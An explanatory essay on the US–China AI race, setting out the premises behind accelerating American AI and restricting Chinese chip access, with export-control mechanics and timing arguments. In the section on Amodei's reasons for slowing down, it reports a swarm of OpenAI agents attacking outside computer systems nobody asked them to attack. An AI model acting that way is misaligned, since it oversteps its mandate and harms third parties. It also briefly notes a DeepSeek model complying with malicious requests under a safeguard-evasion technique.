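# Racing China to Superintelligence: The Case for US Acceleration and for Restricting Chinese Access to Chips

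## The contest over AI and the choices facing Washington

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI), and American politicians usually describe the two countries as being in a race. President Donald Trump declared in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins" (The Straits Times, *Five ways the US and China clash over AI*, 2026). That December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, told a hearing that "losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The idea dates back to at least 2024, when a congressional commission recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

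The finishing line in this picture is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. (The Trump administration also uses "Super Intelligence", written as two words, for AI of every kind.) A nearer milestone is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Rendall and colleagues define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of AI companies expect present trends to continue, and that superintelligence could arrive within three to five years if they do. Other researchers are more sceptical, Segal adds.

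Many American officials, company heads and analysts believe that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, meaning a technological lead so large that rivals could not resist that country. They recommend that Washington speed up American AI development and deny China the technology it would need to catch up, including chips.

### Models, compute and weights

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. It consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with a user's input to produce an answer. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights and has the model predict the next fragment of a word in a stretch of text. The developer then measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, and repeats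 the process across trillions of fragments. In later stages, the model attempts mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour whatever worked.

Compute is the computing power that does all this arithmetic, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. As a rule of thumb, the main stage of training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of fragments in the training text. The six consists of two operations per weight for each guess and four for the correction. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion fragments, would need 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so one chip would take about 9,500 years and a cluster of 100,000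 would take five weeks.

Running the finished model takes compute too, roughly 2 × N operations for every fragment it writes. For the same hypothetical model, a 750-word answer in English takes about 2 × 10^15 operations. It would take 60 billion such answers to match the compute used in training, but a model that works on one task for hours writes far more than 750 words. So a country's stock of chips limits both how strong a model it can train and how many copies it can run.

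The second limit matters more once the copies do AI research. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks this has begun. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI's growing role in building its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. This feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, is called recursive self-improvement.

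Segal describes the scaling laws behind the demand for chips, under which performance rises at predictable rates as models, training data and computing power grow. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* accordingly calls compute "the most important ingredient" of frontier models. The company's testimony to the Senate in December 2025 was more careful, naming advanced chips and the tools to make them as the most significant *controllable* factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra 2025). Chips are easier to control than ideas or data because they are physical goods made in a handful of factories.

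A trained model's weights are stored in a file. Most American frontier companies keep their weights closed, which means the file stays on the company's servers and customers pay to use the model. A developer that releases open weights publishes the file and cannot take it back, and anyone with enough compute can then run or alter the model. Tom's Hardware noted in *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps* that in December 2026 anyone willing to rent the computing power could download leading Chinese models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Someone who steals closed weights can also run or alter the model, given enough compute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, warned in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that China might never need to train its own AGI if it could steal the weights of an American one.

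Distillation copies part of a model's ability without the model's file. The copier sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning written out, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. This is cheap because the stronger model's owner has already paid for the long trial and error that led to good answers, and it requires only a customer's access. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller versions, and the dispute is over distilling another company's model without permission. The US government has accused half a dozen Chinese companies of doing so on an "industrial scale", The Straits Times reported, and the Chinese government calls the accusations unfounded.

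As 2026 ends, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies, have the strongest models. The leading Chinese laboratories include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba's AI unit, and some of their best models have open weights. According to The Straits Times, Moonshot's Kimi K3 almost matched its leading US rivals, though a White House official accused the company of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. The US lead, meaning how many months Chinese models take to match the best American ones, is short, and analysts disagree about how to measure it. The gap in hardware has been much wider. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15 percent.

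### How American law reaches a chip from Taiwan

An export control is a legal requirement to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on AI chips. BIS publishes a technical description of what it controls. A seller whose product fits the description applies for a licence, and BIS grants it, refuses it or attaches conditions. Controlled chips can therefore still be sold abroad. By May 2026, the government had approved licences for Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chip to selected Chinese customers, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*.

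Nvidia designs its chips, largely in California, but does not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them in Taiwan, and a chip can go from there to a customer in Asia without entering the United States. American law still applies to it under the "foreign direct product" rules, through which the United States claims authority over certain foreign-made goods if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or of a plant that relies on American equipment. Engineers lay out the circuits with software from American firms such as Synopsys and Cadence, and TSMC's factories depend on American machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

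Taiwan's factories have a practical reason to comply, since a company that ignored the rules could lose access to software, machines and spare parts. In 2020, TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, after Washington tightened a rule of this kind against it.

The United States then imposed broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. Phenomenal World (2025) describes them as limits on China's access to advanced semiconductors "designed in the United States". In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, a critic of the policy, called them "sweeping, unilateral, extraterritorial", the last because they apply beyond American borders.

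The controls have two obvious weak points. One is smuggling. In 2026 the Justice Department charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with helping to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China, and he has pleaded not guilty. The other is remote access, which means renting the use of chips in a data centre in another country. The chips stay where the seller was allowed to send them, and only questions and answers cross the border.

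### Two meanings of "diffusion"

In the AI Diffusion Rule, a US export regulation of January 2025, "diffusion" means the spread of advanced chips, rented compute and model weights to other countries. Sending a server full of Nvidia chips to a data centre in Malaysia is one example. Washington worries about who ends up using such a server. Scott told the Senate hearing of reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

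Suppose a hospital in Kenya wants software to summarise patients' records and picks a small Chinese model, because the weights are free and the model runs on a computer the hospital already owns. Many writers would call this diffusion too, even though no advanced chip has been shipped. They mean the uptake of AI by firms, governments and foreign customers, for which "adoption" is a clearer name. Segal uses "diffusion" in this sense when he writes that middle-sized powers hope "diffusing AI capabilities into their economies" will matter as much as inventing them.

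The double meaning causes confusion because the same official may want less of the first kind, with fewer advanced chips within reach of Chinese laboratories, and more of the second, with more foreign hospitals using American models. Some uses of the word combine both senses. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told Fox Business that exports let the United States "diffuse and spread the American technology stack around the world". Chips would spread abroad, which is the first sense, so that foreigners would build on them, which is the second.

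### How fast to go, and how much to let China have

Arguments about China and AI often conflate the question of how fast the United States should develop AI with the separate question of how much AI technology it should let China obtain.

The first choice is about speed. Acceleration means deliberately speeding up American frontier development through money, energy, lighter regulation or a state programme. Pacing means limiting how fast frontier models improve so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The second question covers goods and services ranging from chips and chipmaking machines to rented compute, access to American models, and model weights.

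Anthropic's example shows that views on the speed of AI development can change without a change in views on chip exports. In December 2025, Chhabra urged senators to keep chips from China and told them that the company already barred users in China and majority-Chinese-owned firms elsewhere. Nine months later, Amodei announced that he had changed his mind about the speed of AI development, but he still supported chip restrictions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for the United States to seek safety cooperation with China while "holding the line on export controls".

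| Position | Holder | How fast should the US go? | How much should China obtain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go fast and restrict | Leopold Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Fast enough to keep a lead of perhaps two years, part of which it can spend on safety | As little as possible: keep the chip controls and guard algorithms and weights against theft |
| Go fast and sell | Jensen Huang of Nvidia, 2026 | "As fast as we can" | American chips, within limits set by national security and with American buyers first in line |
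| Slow down and restrict | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, autumn 2026 | More slowly than now, without a halt | No advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, and no unauthorised distillation |
| Do not race but cooperate | Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026 | Safety comes before arriving first | A share in joint research on AI safety |

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, and Lawfare reported that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on its thesis. He called the export controls "incredibly prescient" but thought the laboratories' security was so poor that China could take what it needed, and he wanted the largest data centres built in the United States. He argued for speed partly on safety grounds, writing that a two-month lead would leave the United States no margin for caution, while a two-year lead would let it slow down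 at critical moments. He proposed that the United States, once clearly winning, offer China the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise of non-interference in exchange for accepting limits on dangerous uses.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) describes a congressional inquiry into how those chips reached China. "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else," Huang told an interviewer in September 2026, as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*, though he added that Nvidia would never ship anything unsafe. He is less absolute about sales than his opponents sometimes suggest. In Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei*, he argues that restrictions hand Huawei "a protected home market",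 but grants that this "does not mean every sale should be permitted".

Amodei's two reasons for slowing down were recursive self-improvement and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that act on their own over many steps, attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He would place independent evaluators inside each company, have companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and seek coordination with authoritarian governments as far as compliance can be verified. He opposes a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The September essay also backed the chip restrictions and stronger protection against model theft, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public at the time, competes with the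 Chinese laboratories that those measures would hold back.

Rendall and colleagues reject the race itself because the United States might lose, the contest might start a war, or people might lose control of the technology. They doubt that China is currently racing towards superintelligence and fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. They want Washington to work on safety both alone and with Beijing, so that whoever deploys superintelligence first knows how to make it safe. They fit the table a little awkwardly, since someone can support joint safety research without supporting chip sales. Someone could also want both to slow down and to sell chips, though none of these four does.

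The four positions rest on different expectations of what advanced AI will do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. The dominance doctrine holds that the first to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over everyone else, the extinction doctrine that people will lose control of it, and the replacement doctrine that AI will take over much human work without overturning the military or economic order. The paper quotes both Aschenbrenner and Amodei as proponents of the dominance doctrine, although they disagree about speed. Huang has not endorsed any of the three, but he cites 5G as a precedent, saying the United States made a mistake there that it must not repeat. That comparison fits most easily with the replacement doctrine.

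## The argument from superintelligence to restrictions, premise by premise

The case for denying China chips needs premises that the case for racing China does not. The main source for both cases is Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan-style AGI programme five months after the essay appeared. In January 2025 Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, recommended both faster development and strong export controls (Amodei and Pottinger, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, 2025). Amodei defended the controls again later that month, and his company, Anthropic, developed the case for them at length in *2028* (2026).

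None of these authors sets the argument out as a list. As a list, it runs roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence may be only a few years away, because AI is starting to automate AI research.
2. Whoever has it first gains a decisive advantage, or at least a lasting one.
3. A Chinese lead would be far worse than an American one.
4. China can contend for the lead, and will.
5. The faster the United States goes, the likelier it is to be first.

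So the United States should accelerate.

6. A lead is a difference between two countries, and American advances leak to the rival.
7. The United States and its allies control the chips that both countries need.

So the United States should restrict China's access to them.

### AI research done by AI

Premise 1 depends on a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Aschenbrenner extrapolated growth in compute and improvements in algorithms, and concluded that AI able to do an AI researcher's job could arrive by about 2027. A company could then run as many copies of that AI as its chips allow. He pictures 100 million automated researchers making a decade of progress in less than a year and reaching superintelligence. He grants that researchers also need chips to run experiments, so 100,000 times as many researchers would not make progress 100,000 times faster. But he expects them to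 choose better experiments and lose fewer to bugs, and he would be surprised if they did not speed up progress tenfold.

Amodei and Pottinger gave a similar date. They wrote that by 2027 the leading companies' AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering, and would finish tasks that take people months or years.

Google DeepMind published useful evidence in its October 2026 safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model. The Russian technology site iXBT summarised the figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75 percent of DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes left entirely to agents rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September, so people were still involved in about 88 percent. DeepMind also interviewed 12 senior managers and specialists,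 and concluded that AI had not significantly sped up its research as a whole.

These findings conflict less than they might seem to. Suppose researchers spend 40 percent of their time writing code and AI cuts that to zero. The project then takes 60 percent as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which is the most that automating coding alone can achieve. Researchers spend the rest of their time choosing a direction, designing experiments and working out why a training run went wrong, and at DeepMind people still do most of this work.

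The word "significantly" also needs care. DeepMind tracks Gemini's progress with an index built from 92 tests. Since April 2026 the index has risen by 0.118 points a month, about 30 percent faster than the earlier rate of 0.091. DeepMind could not rule out that the difference was due to chance, but this does not show that no speed-up occurred, and six months is a short period in which to detect one. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more money and compute.

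Google's leaders have been less cautious. Sergey Brin, a co-founder, said the same week that the company was getting onto the track of recursive self-improvement. In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs DeepMind, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026). By then Google had more models to show, including one called Neon, so Kavukcuoglu may simply have had newer evidence. But Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he also credited investments DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier, and said there had been no sudden change. Amodei went further than either man, claiming a drastic acceleration since the summer.

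All of these sources have something at stake. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend about $205 billion on AI in 2026, and claims about self-improving models help to justify that spending. Amodei's case for a slowdown rested partly on rapid progress. DeepMind rated the risk from AI-driven research as low so far, which would have been hard to do if it had found a large speed-up. DeepMind's report deserves the most weight because it compares rates of progress before and after a date, but it cannot exclude a moderate acceleration and it predates the newest models.

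AI is probably speeding up AI research by a modest amount that nobody has measured well. That is enough to support premise 1, which requires only a real chance of superintelligence within a few years. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind interviewed for a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within three to twelve months. But a modest speed-up is not enough for a decade of progress in a year, which requires research to move at least ten times faster. DeepMind's 30 percent figure, if it is real, is consistent both with the start of such an acceleration and with research never speeding up that much.

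### What a lead would be worth

Aschenbrenner illustrates premise 2 with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, sensors, tank sights and early stealth aircraft. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be worth as much.

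The comparison depends on how many years of military progress each year of lead represents. Aschenbrenner imagines a century of military progress in less than a decade, or a bit more than ten years of progress per year. At ten years per year, a two-year lead becomes a twenty-year lead in military technology, about what the coalition had over Iraq. At two years per year, it becomes a four-year lead, which is less time than it takes to develop a new fighter aircraft. So his version of premise 2 needs the same tenfold speed-up as his version of premise 1, but in weapons, which have to be tested and manufactured. He expects robots to run the factories, but concedes that unknown frictions could slow progress.

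He also describes a faster route. If AI improves explosively, a lead of a few months could be the difference between roughly human-level systems and far superior ones. The leader might then disable a rival's armed forces by hacking them, even before building any new weapons. His most ambitious claim is that superintelligence would let a country preemptively destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage missiles on the ground, and thousands of cheap interceptors would shoot down any missiles that were launched.

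The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would make a disarming first strike of this kind possible. Such a strike would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 600 nuclear warheads and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each, independently of the rest. On average six warheads survive, and the chance that none does is about one in 400. If six are launched and missile defences have a 90 percent chance of stopping each, at least one still gets through 47 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying all 600 on the ground, the attacker would need about a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each.

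In reality the chances would not be independent. An attacker who disabled the enemy's command system might stop every missile at once, and Aschenbrenner mentions the possibility of remote deactivation. But the attack would then depend on one method that the attacker could never fully rehearse against the real target. A cautious leader might not take that risk even if a superintelligence recommended it. The rival also has time to prepare, for instance by building more warheads or by letting submarine crews fire without orders, though the second would make an accidental war more likely.

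In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. His more careful claims are weaker than Aschenbrenner's. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* says only that a temporary lead might become durable, because AI systems can help make smarter AI systems, and that it is unclear whether an American monopoly would last. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. The company expects a continuing contest in which more compute allows more experiments, which yield better algorithms.

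If China goes through the same acceleration six months after the United States, it stays six months behind, but the gap in ability grows. When progress is three times as fast as before, a six-month lead equals eighteen months of progress at the old speed. That advantage will last only if the United States uses the six months to secure a lasting benefit, such as a better defence or a settlement on its own terms, or if China lacks some input it needs to repeat the acceleration.

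Theft could erase the advantage. Aschenbrenner, who warned about stolen weights, also thinks a spy could pass on the key algorithmic ideas in an hour-long call. He concludes that the laboratories should be locked down, but a sceptic could conclude that being first might bring little advantage. The size of that advantage would depend partly on chips, since a thief with a tenth of the compute could run only a tenth as many copies of the stolen model. Premise 2 is therefore conditional. The first country to build superintelligence would gain a large advantage if AI greatly speeds up military research and if the country can keep its models to itself. Even then, "decisive" would be too strong a word for an advantage over a rival that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

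### Whose lead, and under whose control

Dictators have always needed soldiers, policemen and informers, and these people sometimes refuse orders or change sides. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this limit on dictators' power, and points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. Aschenbrenner fears above all that such a dictatorship would be permanent, because a ruler with a perfectly obedient robotic army would not have to worry about coups or uprisings.

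The best ground for premise 3 is that countries with free debate and competing centres of power can notice and correct their mistakes. Aschenbrenner wants such countries to lead for this reason, though he says he does not know what the right values are. The argument does not require anyone to believe that Americans are wiser or kinder. Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. It says that only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

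But an American president could use the same technology. Amodei describes an automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders professional soldiers might have refused, and surveillance software that infers the private details of every citizen's life. He also worries about companies, citing the East India Company, which took on the powers of a state, and concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of such systems. He would ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement and give courts or a legal panel something like an off switch for those the military uses abroad.

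Aschenbrenner spends much less time on this danger, although his own proposals would increase it. He expects the leading laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a single project led by the federal government. He hopes that Americans can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" to stop that government from abusing its position. But the framers of the Constitution divided power among people who could refuse to cooperate with one another, and under premise 3, human cooperation is no longer needed.

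A writer for 404 Media, responding to Amodei's 2025 essay, would choose an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one if forced to, but objected that these are not the only choices. This seems right. Premise 3 gives a strong reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, given how the Chinese Communist Party already uses surveillance. But it compares only those two outcomes, so it gives no reason to think that racing is better than every alternative. The case for preferring an American lead is also weaker if American institutions fail to keep control of the technology.

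Premise 4 has held up well on China's abilities. In 2024 Aschenbrenner warned against underestimating China, because it could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100 and had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the entire US capacity. Six months later DeepSeek released a model that Amodei judged close to American models seven to ten months older. It is much less clear whether Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first.

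### Why going faster may not widen the gap

Premises 1 to 4 are reasons to be first, and premise 5 is the means. The USCC turned premise 5 into policy advice in November 2024. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) begins with the Manhattan-style programme to build AGI. The list defines AGI as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, among other things, so the Commission was in effect asking for superintelligence. It wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill an order ahead of all others.

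Aschenbrenner had presented his own version as a forecast, writing that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028, with Congress appropriating trillions for chips and power. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds his predictions more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. At the end of 2026, the leading laboratories are still competing private companies.

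Acceleration is worthwhile if Δp × D is greater than C, where Δp is the increase in the probability that the United States is first, D is the difference in value between an American and a Chinese lead, and C is the harm from going faster, including the time lost for safety work. Suppose acceleration raises the chance of an American win from 80 to 85 percent, and losing control of AI would be twice as bad as a Chinese lead. Then acceleration is no longer worthwhile once it adds 2.5 percentage points to the risk of losing control. These numbers are made up, but the example shows that a large D, which premise 3 provides, can't justify acceleration without an estimate of Δp, which is small if the United States is already very likely to win.

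It is also unclear whether speeding up American development would improve the US position relative to China. Suppose American companies are 24 months from superintelligence and Chinese companies are 30 months away, and heavy US government spending brings the American date forward by six months. If the Chinese companies rely only on their own work, the American lead doubles to 12 months. If they progress entirely by copying American work, their date also moves forward by six months, so the lead stays at six months and both countries have less time to prepare.

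If the United States speeds up by *s* months and a share *k* of the gain leaks to China, the lead grows by *s* × (1 − *k*) months. If half of the gain leaks, six months of acceleration add three months to the lead. This is the point of premise 6. Distillation is one leak and espionage is another. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies open thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation. Both leaks increase *k*, although nobody can reliably estimate it.

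If restrictions delay China by *d* months, the lead grows by the full *d*, even if American speed doesn't change. Restrictions on distillation also reduce *k*, so more of any American acceleration adds to the lead. Shortly after DeepSeek's release, Amodei told Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that the US could stay ahead by accelerating or by holding China back, but that the more it accelerates, "the less time you have to be careful". He wanted some acceleration but preferred export controls because they widen the gap without reducing that time.

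### Chips as the lever

Amodei argued that chips are a better target for restrictions than money or talent. He thought that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, some of them apparently smuggled. This did not trouble Amodei, because smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but could hardly hide $100 billion. He expected two AI superpowers if China got millions of chips, and otherwise only one, at least for a time.

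DeepSeek's efficiency did not change his mind either. He estimated that new ideas had been making a given level of ability roughly four times cheaper to reach each year, and companies spent the savings on training stronger models. If two laboratories have equally good ideas, the one with more chips will therefore win. Anthropic adds that finding the ideas also takes compute. According to an analysis it cites, Huawei will produce only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

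Although Aschenbrenner praises the controls, he is much less sure of premise 7. He thought that electricity and construction would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and that China was better at both. A footnote in *Situational Awareness* estimates how much inferior chip factories would raise the cost of a data centre. Manufacturing makes up less than 20 percent of the price of an Nvidia chip, because Nvidia's profit margin is so high, and chips make up at most 60 percent of the cost of a data centre. Manufacturing the chips therefore accounts for less than 12 percent of the total. If inferior factories tripled that expense, the data centre would cost at most 24 percent more, which a determined government could easily pay.

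The strongest reply to this price calculation is that a 24 percent surcharge is irrelevant if Chinese factories cannot produce enough chips at any price. Aschenbrenner himself called the volume of Chinese production a critical open question, and Anthropic's figures for Huawei so far seem to support premise 7. However, those figures are projections from company roadmaps, and Anthropic wants the controls tightened.

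Anthropic built its two scenarios for 2028 on this premise. In the first, Washington has closed the loopholes involving smuggling, rented compute and chipmaking equipment, and has curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and their lead is growing. China doesn't get the abilities that American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies write the rules for AI, most of the world runs on American models, and Beijing has reason to bargain.

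In the second scenario, Washington has done little or has loosened the rules, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China's companies, security services and army make up for the gap by adopting AI faster. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, using older Chinese chips. China can spare these chips because its own laboratories run on American ones that are licensed, smuggled or rented abroad.

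The two scenarios differ mainly in what Washington does, and they leave out at least two important possibilities. China might catch up with its own chips even if Washington tightens every rule. Transformative AI might also fail to arrive by 2028, although Anthropic assumes in both scenarios that it will. Together, these omissions are the most serious problem for the case for restricting Chinese access to chips.

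### The race between superintelligence and China's chip industry

A ban on selling chips to China leaves Chinese laboratories short of compute now, but it also gives Chinese chipmakers many customers who can't buy elsewhere. Revenue and feedback from those customers may help the chipmakers improve sooner than they would have in competition with Nvidia. The compute shortage eases as they improve, so the controls are worthwhile only if superintelligence arrives before China's chip industry matures.

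Amodei accepts the objection's reasoning but thinks China would catch up too late for it to matter much. When Schneider put Nvidia's version of the objection to him, he agreed that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years. But he thought the critical period would be 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest, which made 10 to 15 years "almost irrelevant".

Suppose that under strict controls, China's chip industry could supply its laboratories with as many good chips as they need starting in 2031, but that it would have reached this point only in 2036 if Nvidia had kept selling freely. The effect of the controls then depends on when superintelligence arrives.

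| Superintelligence arrives in | With controls (Chinese industry matures in 2031) | With continued sales (Chinese industry matures in 2036) |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | China is short of chips when it matters most | China has American chips when it matters most |
| 2034 | China has had its own supply for three years, and Washington has nothing left to withhold | China still depends on American chips, and Washington could still cut it off |

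If superintelligence arrives in 2028, the controls succeed with three years to spare. If it arrives in 2034, they have deprived American companies of years of sales and used up Washington's leverage before it was needed. Nobody knows the arrival date, so the decision is a bet. Let *q* be the probability that superintelligence comes before 2031, *B* the benefit of the controls if it does, and *K* the loss from them if it does not. The controls are worth having if *q* × *B* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *K*. If *B* and *K* are equal, *q* has to exceed 50 percent, but if *B* is three times *K*, it only has to exceed 25 percent. This explains why people who think superintelligence would decide everything support controls even when they are unsure that it is close.

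The example is simplified. Laboratories that were short of compute until 2031 might still be behind in 2034. Selling now and cutting China off later is also a weaker option than the table suggests, because the chips already delivered would go on working. Both points favour early controls. But an industry matures gradually, so the shortage can begin to ease well before 2031, and even if superintelligence arrived in 2030, it might come too late for controls to have their full benefit.

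Anthropic disputes the assumption that controls bring the date of maturity forward. Beijing launched its main programmes for the chip industry years before the 2022 controls, and has spent enormous sums without closing the gap. If China was going to build its own industry as fast as it could in any case, then K is small and the controls have little downside. This argument has some merit, but government money is not the same as paying customers, and a laboratory that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to put up with worse ones. Controls on chipmaking machines also slow Chinese factories down, which pushes the date back while the ban on chips brings it forward.

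The timing argument also ties restriction to speed more closely than premises 6 and 7 do. Once Washington has cut China off, American companies in the example have until about 2031 to make use of the shortage. Moving superintelligence from 2032 to 2030 would mean it arrived before the shortage ended. Someone who supports controls for this reason therefore has a motive to hurry, even if they would otherwise have been content to go slowly. The same reasoning makes it awkward to support both the controls and a long slowdown.

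### How the two conclusions come apart

Premises 1 to 5 alone give no reason to restrict anything. If American advances never leaked and China could make all the chips it wanted, the best way for the US to stay ahead would be to develop AI faster, and selling chips to China would help fund that. Premise 6 gives a reason why speed may not be enough, and premise 7 identifies something Washington can withhold. Jensen Huang can still oppose restrictions by denying premise 7, on the grounds that Huawei will fill the gap, or by accepting it but expecting the timing to work out badly.

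The second conclusion also doesn't depend on the first. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away may still want to keep American chips out of Chinese weapons and surveillance systems. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Governments have long made this kind of argument for export controls on machine tools and jet engines, and it needs neither premise 1 nor premise 2. Amodei separated the two conclusions in another way when he changed his mind in September 2026, giving up the first but keeping the second.

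The USCC treats the two conclusions as separate matters in its lists of recommendations. In 2024 it listed the AGI programme first, in a chapter on emerging technologies, and stronger export controls sixteenth, in a chapter on trade and economic policy. It justified the controls by the security risks of advanced technology in general, without mentioning AGI. It asked for more experts and enforcement agents at BIS, and for a task force to work out how to limit China's access. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opened with a proposal for a new agency to counter China's evasion of export controls and sanctions. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Commission also wanted to replace the "presumption of denial" for controlled AI chips, under which an exporter can still try to get a licence, with a stricter "policy of denial".

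## What the export rules restrict, from 2025 to November 2026

In October 2022, BIS began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips and the machines that make them to China. A year later, a second BIS rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), changed the technical limits, added other countries, and extended the chip requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate.

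Under these rules, a Chinese company could not lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips but could rent them from a Malaysian data centre. BIS has since tried two ways of closing this gap. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited how many chips most countries could have, while the rule of November 2026 limits how much compute foreign data centres may supply to Chinese customers. Between the two rules, BIS made it easier to sell some chips directly to China.

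### How BIS counts compute

BIS measures chips in a unit called total processing performance, or TPP. The arithmetic inside an AI model consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, a step that engineers call a multiply-accumulate. For each chip,

TPP = 2 × *r* × *b*

where *r* is the largest number of multiply-accumulates the chip can do in a second, in trillions, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The 2 is there because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Chips usually work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by *b* gives a similar score whichever format the maker advertises.

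Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. It does half as many on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same score. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but does arithmetic at the same speed, so it also scores 15,832. BIS's strictest chip controls start at 4,800 TPP, or lower for chips with high performance for their area. That is just low enough to cover the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020 and which scores 4,992.

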